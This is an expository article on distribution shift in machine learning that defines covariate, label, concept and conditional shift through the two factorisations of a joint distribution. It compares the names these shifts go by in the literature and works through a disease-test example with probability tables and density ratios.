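# Covariate, Label, Concept and Conditional Shift: Four Ways a Source and a Target Domain Can Differ

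## Domains and the two ways to factorise a joint distribution

Distribution shift, sometimes called dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a model trained on scans from one hospital may be used at another where the patients are older or the scanner is newer. Researchers commonly sort these differences into covariate, label, concept and conditional shift, according to which part of a probability distribution has changed. This classification relies on the two ways to write the joint distribution of two quantities as a product.

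### Inputs, labels and the assumption behind training

The setting is supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer. Each example pairs an input, X, which the model receives, with a label, Y, which it has to predict. In an example from Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the input is a student's average homework grade and the label is whether the student passes the final exam. The training set consists of last year's students, whose grades and results are known. A learning algorithm uses this set to select a prediction rule, such as predicting a pass for grades above a threshold. A rule that assigns each input to one of a few fixed categories is called a classifier.

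The rule is for students who have not yet sat the exam, so its success on last year's students matters only if it carries over. To ensure that it does, Seldin assumes that the training pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning separate draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, and that new pairs come from that same distribution. If someone fixes a rule before looking at the data, any new pair could equally have been in the training set, so the rule's average error on that set is an unbiased estimate of its error on new cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, with n cases, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) or more with probability at most δ. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.04. A rule that an algorithm picked for fitting the training set will look better on that set than it is, so practitioners measure its error on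 a separate test set that was not used to choose it.

This argument does not cover cases drawn from a different distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy can change dramatically even though both are in English. The usual test set cannot reveal such a change. Cho (2024) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that it comes from the same distribution as the training set, so a good score on it is evidence only about that distribution. Cho adds that a model is rarely used on the same distribution it was trained on, because the world changes.

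How demanding the assumption is depends on the use. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, gives the example of recognising car models from photographs. Pictures taken over a short period satisfy the assumption, but pictures taken over several decades do not, because the cars have changed. Photographs from Italy may be suitable for a model used in Rome or Milan but not for one used in Tokyo. Scardapane also warns against collecting the pictures near a Tesla dealership, and treats that as a failure of independence. It fits better as a failure of identical distribution, because such pictures can be independent of one another and still come from the wrong distribution.

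### Joint distributions and domains

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of an input and a label. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, treat it as a model of a population, such as all eligible voters in the United States with their ages, incomes and states of residence. Drawing an i.i.d. sample then means repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random. In almost all prediction problems, nobody has access to the whole population, so the joint distribution remains a theoretical object, and the data are a sample from it.

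Dive into Deep Learning's *Probability and Statistics*, a chapter of an online textbook, considers the joint distribution of rain and umbrellas on a random day. Rain with an umbrella has probability 0.25, rain without one 0.05, an umbrella on a dry day 0.10, and neither 0.60. Adding the two rainy entries gives P(rain) = 0.30. This is a marginal probability, the probability of one variable's value regardless of the other variable. The marginal probabilities of all of a variable's values make up its marginal distribution. To get a conditional distribution, we keep only the cases that meet a condition and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Among rainy days, the probability of an umbrella is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, compared with 0.35 over all days. If rain and umbrellas were independent, the probability of rain with an umbrella would be 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Prediction requires the input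 X and the label Y to be dependent, because otherwise knowing X would not help in guessing Y.

A domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs and labels, as defined in *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (Akrout, Feriani and colleagues, 2023). A model is trained on data from the source domain, P_s(X,Y), and used on data from the target domain, P_t(X,Y). Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define domains in the same way and add that the source data have labels, while the target domain, which is the one of interest, may provide only unlabelled inputs. Lecture notes from MIT's machine-learning course *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) give the examples of financial markets that change over time, hospitals with different patients, and speakers with different accents.

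Two domains can differ without anyone noticing during development. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but none of these would have distinguished sick from healthy among the older men the test was meant for.

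Two domains can also differ in one respect and agree in another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland by altitude and average annual temperature. The two joint distributions may be rather different because the stations stand at different altitudes, yet the distribution of temperature at any given altitude may be nearly the same in both countries. This agreement becomes visible when each joint distribution is factorised into the distribution of altitude and the distribution of temperature given altitude.

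Not everyone uses the word "domain" this way. Wang and Deng (2018), in *Deep Visual Domain Adaptation*, define a domain as a space of inputs with a distribution P(X), and assign P(Y|X) to a separate object, the task. Under that definition, two hospitals with the same mix of scans share a domain even if their doctors diagnose the same scan differently, in which case they differ in task. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) pairs an input distribution with a labelling function with values between 0 and 1. If one reads such a value as the probability of a "yes", the pair carries the same information as the joint distribution of an input and a yes-or-no label. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, also include the sets of possible inputs and labels in the domain, so going from images to text changes the domain.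 They keep the term domain adaptation for cases where both sets stay the same and only the probabilities change. In those cases, one can compare source and target piece by piece.

### The two factorisations and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of a label y given an input x is, by definition, their joint probability divided by the marginal probability of the input:

P(Y=y | X=x) = P(X=x, Y=y) / P(X=x).

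The definition requires P(X=x) to be greater than zero. For an input that never occurs the ratio has no value, and no amount of data from that domain will supply one. Multiplying both sides by P(X=x), and writing the result for all values at once, gives the first factorisation:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X).

The definition treats the two variables alike. Conditioning on the label instead of the input, and multiplying by P(Y), gives the second:

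P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

Both products equal the same joint distribution, so they equal each other. Dividing by P(X) then yields Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X).

The denominator, P(X=x), can be computed from the terms in the numerator by summing P(X=x | Y=y) P(Y=y) over all labels y. For continuous quantities such as height, the algebra is the same except that densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

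The two products contain four factors between them:

- The input distribution, P(X), is how often each input occurs, whatever its label.
- The concept distribution, P(Y|X), is the probability of each label given the input. It is what a classifier tries to learn.
- The label distribution, P(Y), is how often each label occurs, whatever the input.
- The class-conditional distribution, P(X|Y), is the distribution of inputs among cases with a given label.

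Akrout and colleagues call the last of these the conditional distribution, but the longer name avoids ambiguity because P(Y|X) is also a conditional distribution. Two families of learning methods differ in which factors they estimate. In Scardapane's terms, discriminative methods estimate P(Y|X) directly, while generative methods estimate P(X) or P(X|Y). A generative classifier then obtains P(Y|X) through Bayes' rule.

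People easily confuse P(X|Y) with P(Y|X), but the two can differ greatly. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, an HIV test detects every infection and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If 15 people in 10,000 carry the virus, all 15 test positive, as do about 100 of the 9,985 people without it. The probability of a positive test given infection is 1, but the probability of infection given a positive test is about 0.13.

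### A disease and its test

A similar case with rounder numbers can serve as a source domain. Let Y be 1 for people who have a disease and 0 for people who do not, and let X be 1 for a positive test result and 0 for a negative one. One person in five has the disease, so P(Y=1) = 0.2. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease, so P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.9, and for 10% of people without it, so P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.1.

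These three numbers determine P(Y) and P(X|Y), whose product is the joint distribution. A person is sick and tests positive with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and is healthy and tests positive with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The corresponding probabilities for a negative test are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| Source domain | Y=1 (disease) | Y=0 (no disease) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
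| X=1 (positive) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| X=0 (negative) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same table also gives the other factorisation. The right-hand column is the input distribution, with P(X=1) = 0.26. Dividing each entry by its row total gives the concept distribution, in which the probability of disease is P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69 after a positive test and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.03 after a negative one. The best classifier for this domain therefore predicts disease after a positive test and health after a negative one. It is wrong for the 8% of people who are healthy but test positive and the 2% who are sick but test negative, an error rate of 0.10. Predicting that everyone is healthy would give an error rate of 0.20.

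Doctors know that the disease produces the test result, but the table does not contain that knowledge. A programmer could simulate these patients by drawing the disease first, with probability 0.2, and then the test result. Drawing the test result first, with probability 0.26 of a positive, and then the disease, with probability 0.69 or 0.03, would produce the same table in the long run. Every joint distribution can be factorised both ways, so neither factorisation by itself shows which variable is the cause. Cho notes that, in a diagram with an arrow between two variables, Bayes' rule always allows one to reverse the arrow without changing the joint distribution. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives the example of the frequency of storks and the human birth rate, which are correlated across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks,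 or economic development might drive both, and one cannot tell which from observations of the two quantities without further assumptions. Akrout and colleagues nevertheless associate P(X|Y)P(Y) with causation from Y to X and P(Y|X)P(X) with causation from X to Y, which, taken literally, would mean that the two variables in every pair cause each other.

Even exact knowledge of the source table is not enough to predict the target without an assumption about how the two are related. Dive into Deep Learning describes a world in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. Cho generalises this by keeping P(X) fixed and replacing each P(Y=1|X) with one minus its value. In the disease example, this makes the probability of illness 0.31 after a positive test and 0.97 after a negative one. The classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 90%, and the more accurately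 a model has learned the source, the worse it performs on the target. Positive results still make up 26% of all tests, so a clinic that saw only test results would not detect the change.

Methods for handling a shift therefore make an assumption about what has stayed the same. The factorisations let us state this assumption precisely, by saying that one factor has changed and the other factor in the same product has not. The four factors give four such assumptions, one for each standard shift.

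## The four shifts defined, and the names they go by

Each of the four shifts is named after the factor that differs between source and target. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable, and "concept" is an older machine-learning term for the rule that links inputs to labels.

| Shift | Factor that differs | Factor that stays the same in a pure shift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A survey on the main square reaches mostly people who live in the city centre |
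| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A tomato counts as a vegetable in one country and as a fruit in another |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Motorbikes are more common in Taipei than in Tokyo |
| Conditional shift | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | Street lamps sparkle at night, while pedestrians disappear into the dark |

The survey example comes from Kouw and Loog's *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. The input is where a person lives, and the label is their answer when asked whether the city is overpopulated. Interviewing more people from the centre changes P(X) but not how people in any one district answer. The tomato example comes from *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* by Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022). The other two come from *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), and apply to a program that recognises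 objects in street scenes.

### Weak and strict definitions

The table's second and third columns correspond to two definitions that the literature often mixes. Under the weak definition, any difference in P(X) is a covariate shift, any difference in P(Y) is a label shift, and so on. In their 2022 review, Liu and colleagues define all four shifts this way, as do Akrout and colleagues. Both give four inequalities, such as P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X), with no further conditions.

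The strict definition also requires the other factor in the same product to stay the same, and a shift that meets it is a pure shift. Kouw and Loog use each name only for cases where a single component differs, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives its types of shift "by fixing one of the factors". Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes each shift as a replacement, so a covariate shift turns P_s(Y|X)P_s(X) into P_s(Y|X)P_t(X).

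Under the weak definition, one change can have several names. Suppose the disease from the earlier example becomes more common, so that half the people in the target domain have it, while the test works as before. The share of positive results rises from 0.26 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so P(X) has changed. The probability of disease after a positive result rises from 0.69 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so P(Y|X) has also changed. By the weak definition, this is a label shift, a covariate shift and a concept shift. By the strict definition, it is just a label shift, because only P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

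The weak definition also makes a common assumption contradictory. Akrout and colleagues note that researchers often study each shift independently, and that existing algorithms assume the other shifts are absent. Under the weak definition, assuming this for covariate shift would mean that P(X) changes while P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) all stay the same. But P(Y) and P(X|Y) together determine the joint distribution, and therefore P(X), so P(X) could not change. The assumption is coherent only if it applies just to the other factor in the same factorization of the joint distribution, which for P(X) is P(Y|X).

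Even under the strict definitions, a change can have two names or none. Suppose that 26% of people still test positive and 20% are still sick, but only 10% are both, instead of 18%. P(X) and P(Y) are unchanged, but the probability of a positive result for a sick person has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability of disease after a positive result has fallen from 0.69 to 0.38. This is both a pure concept shift and a pure conditional shift. Many other changes fit none of the four strict definitions, as usually happens when the disease becomes more common and the test also becomes less accurate. Kouw and Loog call such cases general domain shifts, and warn that learning will often not be possible unless the two domains are related in some other way that a method can exploit.

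Some authors use both definitions in the same work. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) first describes covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an input, unchanged. Its formal definition then compares only the input distributions. Someone monitoring a model without labels can establish a covariate shift in this weaker sense, but cannot conclude from it that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

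### From covariate shift to dataset shift

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper covers cases such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira's definition, as quoted in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), compares only the two input densities. The proposed remedy, which weights each observation by the ratio of those densities, works only if P(Y|X) also stays the same, because a weight that depends only on the input cannot correct a change in P(Y|X).

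The term soon took on a much wider meaning. In 2006, Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, applied it to any case where training and test data come from different distributions. In 2009, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues separated the two meanings again in a book they edited, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. They used "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions and kept "covariate shift" for cases where P(Y|X) stays the same.

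The book's opening chapter, by Storkey, distinguishes six cases: covariate shift, prior probability shift, domain shift, source component shift, imbalanced data and sample selection bias. Prior probability shift is the same as label shift, since the "prior" probability of a label is its probability before anyone has looked at the input. Not every case corresponds to a factor of the joint distribution. Sample selection bias, for example, is a way a shift can arise.

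Storkey's list does not include concept shift, which comes from separate research on "concept drift", where a learner receives data over time and the right answers change. Michel traces one explanation to a 1996 paper by Widmer and Kubat, who attributed such changes to an unknown context. For instance, two professional translators may translate the same sentence differently because they were educated differently. If a program cannot observe which of them supplied the translation, the same input will seem to have a new label.

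### Moreno-Torres and colleagues' causal scheme

In a 2012 paper, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found six other names for dataset shift as a whole, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Several authors required P(Y|X) to stay the same, whereas Cieslak and Chawla required it to change. The 2012 paper, which Chawla co-authored, proposed a common convention.

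Following Fawcett and Flach, Moreno-Torres and colleagues divide classification problems by the direction of causation. In X→Y problems the input determines the label, as in their example of credit-card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In Y→X problems the label determines the input, as in medical diagnosis, where a disease produces the symptoms. They factorise the joint distribution as P(Y|X)P(X) in X→Y problems and as P(X|Y)P(Y) in Y→X problems, and they name a shift according to which factor has changed.

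| Problem | Only the marginal distribution changes | Only the conditional distribution changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | Covariate shift: P(X) | Concept shift: P(Y\|X) | No name |
| Y→X | Prior probability shift: P(Y) | Concept shift: P(X\|Y) | No name |

Under this scheme, covariate shift can appear only in X→Y problems and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. Concept shift can appear in both, but it refers to a different factor in each.

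The paper illustrates the shifts with a single numerical input. In the source domain of an X→Y problem, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and label 1 is likely for inputs above zero. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1, but label 1 is still likely for inputs above zero. Under concept shift, the clusters stay in place, but label 1 becomes likely only in a middle band of inputs. The example of prior probability shift is a Y→X problem with two classes that are equally common in the source domain. In the target domain, one class makes up 70% of cases, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

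Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the cases in which both factors change. They considered these cases rarer, and so hard as to be "impossible to solve".

All of these definitions are strict, with causal direction as an additional condition. The condition is there because a change in the world is more likely to affect only one factor when the product follows the causal direction. However, it leaves some easily described changes without a name. Suppose that a clinic in the disease example selects patients partly by test result, so that 50% of them test positive instead of 26%. The probability of disease after each result stays the same, which makes this a covariate shift under the strict definition. But diagnosis is a Y→X problem, where the scheme does not allow covariate shift. The share of sick patients rises from 0.20 to 0.36, and the share of positive results among the sick rises from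 0.90 to 0.96. Both factors of P(X|Y)P(Y) have changed, so the case belongs with those the scheme treats as impossible, even though everything a classifier learned about P(Y|X) in the source remains correct.

The scheme also requires users to know the causal direction. The blog post *Dataset Shifts* adopts the scheme and calls the two kinds of concept shift "concept shift i", for changes in P(Y|X), and "concept shift ii", for changes in P(X|Y). Its author concedes that the causal direction is probably very hard to determine in practice, and that many problems fit neither direction.

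The direction is known for MNIST, for example, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Volunteers received printed forms that specified which digits to write, so the labels came before the images. Distorting the images afterwards changes P(X|Y), so it is a concept shift ii. The post adds that machine-learning papers often call any change in P(X) a covariate shift, even if P(Y|X) also changes.

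### The fourth name

Conditional shift was the last of the four to be treated as a separate category. The name appears in the title of a 2013 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Domain adaptation under target and conditional shift*. "Target" here means the target variable, or label, not the target domain, so target shift is another name for label shift. Liu and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, describe the work as considering changes in both P(Y) and P(X|Y) where the label causes the input, under a linearity assumption that Liu and colleagues find somewhat unrealistic.

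The name "conditional shift" was slow to appear in surveys. Kouw and Loog's 2018 introduction describes three pure shifts (prior, covariate and concept shift) and has no separate category for a change in P(X|Y). Lemberger and Panico's *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) covers the same three and adds "subspace mapping", in which an unknown distortion affects the target inputs. This is close to conditional shift, since distorting the inputs generally changes P(X|Y), but it is defined by a transformation of the inputs rather than by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

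A paper can also have a good reason to leave out conditional shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* deals with quantification, which means estimating how common each class is in the target domain. In a pure conditional shift, P(Y) stays the same, so the target has the same class frequencies as the source.

All four shifts appear together in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper and 2022 review, and in Akrout and colleagues' 2023 survey. Liu and colleagues credit the division to a 2018 work by Kouw, although the introduction that Kouw and Loog wrote that year names only three types. The four-way tables name a shift for every factor, but they omit the requirement, included in the 2012 and 2018 definitions, that the other factor stay the same, so their categories overlap where the earlier ones were mostly separate.

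### Synonyms and clashes

| Factor that changes | Name in the four-way division | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | Covariate shift | Population drift, feature shift, virtual drift |
| P(Y\|X) | Concept shift | Concept drift, real drift, class definition change, functional relation change, semantic shift, conditional distribution shift, concept shift i |
| P(Y) | Label shift | Prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift, global drift, change in class distribution |
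| P(X\|Y) | Conditional shift | Concept shift (in Y→X problems), concept shift ii |

Many of these names differ only in emphasis. "Drift" usually suggests a gradual change over time, whereas "shift" suits a comparison between two fixed domains. Researchers who work on data streams call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift. "Population drift" has a looser meaning than the table shows. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as an equivalent of covariate shift, but one of the definitions they quote covers any change in a population's distribution over time.

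The confusion is more serious when authors use one name for different factors. *Strategies for Conceptual Change in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which is almost the reverse of the usual meaning. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses "concept shift" for a change in either conditional distribution, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues do, but does not tie the two versions to a causal direction.

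Label shift usually means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) instead defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues do the same in their concluding summary, contradicting their own formal definition. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all inputs, so if P(Y|X) stays the same, P(Y) can change only when P(X) changes. This definition therefore makes label shift a special case of covariate shift.

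The word "conditional" is also ambiguous. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses "conditional distribution shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is concept shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) introduces "Conditional Probability Shift", which assumes that P(Y|Z) changes for some subset Z of the input variables, while the distribution of the remaining inputs given Y and Z stays the same. If Z is age, for example, a disease may become more common among the old while its symptoms at any given age stay the same. Despite its name, this shift generalizes label shift rather than conditional shift, since it reduces to ordinary label shift when Z is empty.

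Other terms describe how a shift arises. Michel calls the division by factors "mechanistic" and contrasts it with a "causal" division by real-world origin, such as the passage of time or how people collected the data. "Causal" here refers to what produced the shift, not whether X causes Y. Moreno-Torres and colleagues likewise treat sample selection bias as a cause, and object to its use as a synonym for covariate shift. Selection can produce a covariate shift if it depends on the inputs, or a label shift if it depends on the labels.

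Michel's mechanistic list also includes sub-population shift, in which both domains are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. The groups determine which factors change. If each group consists of the cases with one label, the result is a pure label shift.

Recent work has not settled on the four-way division. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) recognise two main types, covariate shift and concept shift (also called semantic shift). Their definition of covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to stay the same, while their definition of concept shift does not restrict P(X).

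They also count new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs encounters a fox. The term fits awkwardly here because foxes had probability zero in the source, so P(Y) has changed, and P(X|Y) for foxes has no source value to compare with. Liu and colleagues (2021) treat the opposite situation, in which some source classes are missing from the target, as a special case of label shift.

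*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound a model's error in the target domain, and it also uses only P(X) and P(Y|X). These two factors are enough because together they determine the joint distribution, so any two domains that differ must differ in at least one of them. Under the weak definition, covariate and concept shift therefore cover every possible case, and a label shift appears as a change in P(X), in P(Y|X) or, as with the more common disease, in both.

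## How a change in one factor alters the others

The joint distribution equals both P(Y|X)P(X) and P(X|Y)P(Y), so any shift changes at least one factor in each product. At least two of the four factors therefore change, even though each pure shift is named after only one.

In each product, a shift can change the marginal distribution, the conditional distribution or both. That makes nine combinations, which go by these names under the strict definitions:

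| | Only P(Y) changes | Only P(X\|Y) changes | P(Y) and P(X\|Y) change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P(X) changes | Covariate and label shift | Covariate and conditional shift | Covariate shift |
| Only P(Y\|X) changes | Concept and label shift | Concept and conditional shift | Concept shift |
| P(X) and P(Y\|X) change | Label shift | Conditional shift | No name |

A shift that fits exactly one of the four definitions changes three of the four factors. The usual definitions omit this because each covers only one of the two ways to factor the joint distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) observe in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the literature often leaves unspecified what happens to the remaining factors.

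### Four changes to the disease example

In the source domain, 20% of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Each of the following targets changes one factor and keeps the other factor in the same product:

- Label shift: the disease spreads until half the population has it.
- Covariate shift: a clinic selects patients so that half of them test positive.
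- Concept shift: doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease, and only 50% of people with a positive test now count as sick, instead of 69%. Nothing changes for people with a negative test.
- Conditional shift: a new variant of the disease makes the test less sensitive, so that it detects 60% of the sick instead of 90%.

Multiplying the two factors gives the joint distribution in each target:

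| Domain | Sick, positive | Healthy, positive | Sick, negative | Healthy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Label shift | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Covariate shift | 0.346 | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.486 |
| Concept shift | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Conditional shift | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

From these entries follow all four factors. Each conditional distribution takes two columns, one for each value of the condition.

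| Domain | P(X=1) | P(Y=1\|X=1) | P(Y=1\|X=0) | P(Y=1) | P(X=1\|Y=1) | P(X=1\|Y=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Label shift | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Covariate shift | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Concept shift | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Conditional shift | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

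Each target keeps exactly one factor of the source. Under concept shift, the test's measured sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.87 and its false alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The same people take the same test with the same results, and only the decision about who counts as sick has changed. Label shift and covariate shift both raise the share of positive results to 50%, but half the people are sick under label shift and 36% under covariate shift.

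The marginal distributions change because they are averages of the conditional ones. For the concept distribution, Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives a formula that holds under any shift, provided that the target contains no combination of input and label that is impossible in the source. It extends a well-known correction for label shift. With two labels, it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of health:

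target odds given x = source odds given x × [r(1) / r(0)] × [r(x|1) / r(x|0)].

Here r(y) is P_t(y)/P_s(y), the change in the frequency of label y. Similarly, r(x|y) is P_t(x|y)/P_s(x|y), the change in how often cases with that label have input x.

In the source, the odds of disease after a positive test are 0.18/0.08 = 2.25. The label shift raises the odds of disease in the whole population from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4, so the odds after a positive test rise to 9, a probability of 0.90. The conditional shift multiplies the source odds after a positive test by 0.6/0.9, giving odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.60. Both shifts multiply the odds after a negative test by 4, the label shift because the disease is more common and the conditional shift because sick people test negative four times as often. The probability of disease after a negative test is therefore 0.10 in both rows of the table.

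### The pure shifts in terms of the density ratio

The density ratio combines all these changes in a single function:

w(x,y) = P_t(x,y) / P_s(x,y).

The density ratio of a pair (x,y) is how many times as common the pair is in the target as in the source. Methods that reweight source examples to imitate the target use this ratio as the weight. The ratio has no finite value for a pair that occurs in the target but never in the source, so Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, assumes there are no such pairs. A fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs breaks this assumption.

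Factorising the numerator and the denominator in the same way splits the ratio into two parts, and there are two ways to do it:

w(x,y) = [P_t(x)/P_s(x)] × [P_t(y|x)/P_s(y|x)]

w(x,y) = [P_t(y)/P_s(y)] × [P_t(x|y)/P_s(x|y)].

Averaging w over the labels that accompany an input x in the source, each weighted by P_s(y|x), gives the sum of P_t(x,y)/P_s(x) over all y. That sum is P_t(x)/P_s(x). Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, proves this for labels of any kind, including continuous quantities, along with the matching result for a fixed label: the source average of w given y is P_t(y)/P_s(y). Each pure shift then corresponds to a simple condition on w:

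| Pure shift | Condition on w | Values in the disease example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Depends on x alone | 1.92 for positive tests, 0.68 for negative |
| Label shift | Depends on y alone | 2.5 for the sick, 0.625 for the healthy |
| Concept shift | Source average given each x is 1 | 0.72 for sick and positive, 1.625 for healthy and positive, 1 for negative tests |
| Conditional shift | Source average given each y is 1 | 0.67 for sick and positive, 4 for sick and negative, 1 for the healthy |

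P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, as covariate shift requires, exactly when the weight w = P_t(x, y)/P_s(x, y) depends on x alone. The weight is the product of P_t(x)/P_s(x) and P_t(y|x)/P_s(y|x). If P(Y|X) stays the same, the second ratio is 1, so w equals P_t(x)/P_s(x). Conversely, if w depends on x alone, averaging it over the labels under P_s(y|x) leaves it unchanged. That average is P_t(x)/P_s(x), so the second ratio must be 1 and P(Y|X) has not changed. Swapping x and y in this argument shows that P(X|Y) stays the same, as label shift requires, exactly when w depends on y alone.

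Under concept shift, if one label becomes more likely at a given input, another must become less likely at that input. Among source patients with a positive test, 69% are sick and have weight 0.72, while 31% are healthy and have weight 1.625, so the average weight is 1. Under conditional shift, the weights average to 1 within each label. For example, 90% of the sick patients have weight 0.67 and 10% have weight 4.

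### When two pure shifts coincide

A change is both a covariate shift and a label shift if w depends on x alone and also on y alone. In the disease example, no actual change can meet both conditions. If w depends only on the label, it is the same for sick people who test positive and sick people who test negative. If it also depends only on the test result, it is the same for sick and healthy people with the same result. All four combinations of label and test result then have the same w. Since w averages 1 over the source, it must be 1 everywhere, which means nothing has changed.

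The argument fails only if the support splits into blocks that share no inputs or labels, because w can then take a different value in each block. González and colleagues give the example of two classes whose inputs lie in separate intervals. A perfect disease test is another. If the disease became more common, positive tests would increase by the same amount, but the probability of disease would still be 1 after a positive test and 0 after a negative one.

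*Dive into Deep Learning* calls such cases degenerate, but they may be common in research. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (He, Yang and Wang, 2022) points out that in the most widely used computer-vision tasks, such as recognising digits or objects, the label is quite certain once one has seen the image.

If the input fully determines the label, each x occurs with only one y, so w, the ratio of target to source probability, is a function of x alone. Any shift that stays within the source's support is then a covariate shift. It is also a label shift if w is constant within each class. A change in the proportion of dogs to cats can meet this condition, but a rise in the share of black cats among cats can't, because w then varies within the cat class. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" is not a covariate shift, since it creates pairs that had probability zero in the source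 and so leaves the source's support.

This explains an apparent contradiction in González and colleagues' paper. They describe a program trained on the digits 0 to 9 and used on binary numbers, which contain only 0 and 1. They first conclude that P(Y|X) stays the same, then argue that a change in class frequencies alters it. The first conclusion is right for unmistakable digits. But a scrawl that might be a 1 or a 7 in the source can only be a 1 in the target, so its label probabilities change. To distinguish covariate shift from label shift, González and colleagues also require P(X|Y) to change in a covariate shift. Under this definition, if a disease becomes more common and the test for it is perfect, the change is only a label shift.

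A change is both a label shift and a concept shift if P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) and P(X) stay the same. With two labels, the change in P(X) equals the change in P(Y=1) times the difference between the two class-conditional distributions. P(X) can therefore stay the same only if those two distributions are identical, in which case, as González and colleagues note, nobody could learn to tell the classes apart.

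With three labels, the label distribution P(Y) can change without changing the input distribution P(X), even when P(X|Y) stays fixed. Suppose that a test is always positive for people with disease A, positive half the time for people with disease B and never positive for healthy people. If each group makes up a third of the population, half of all tests are positive. If A and the healthy group each grow to 40% while B shrinks to 20%, half of all tests are still positive, but the probability of disease A after a positive test rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

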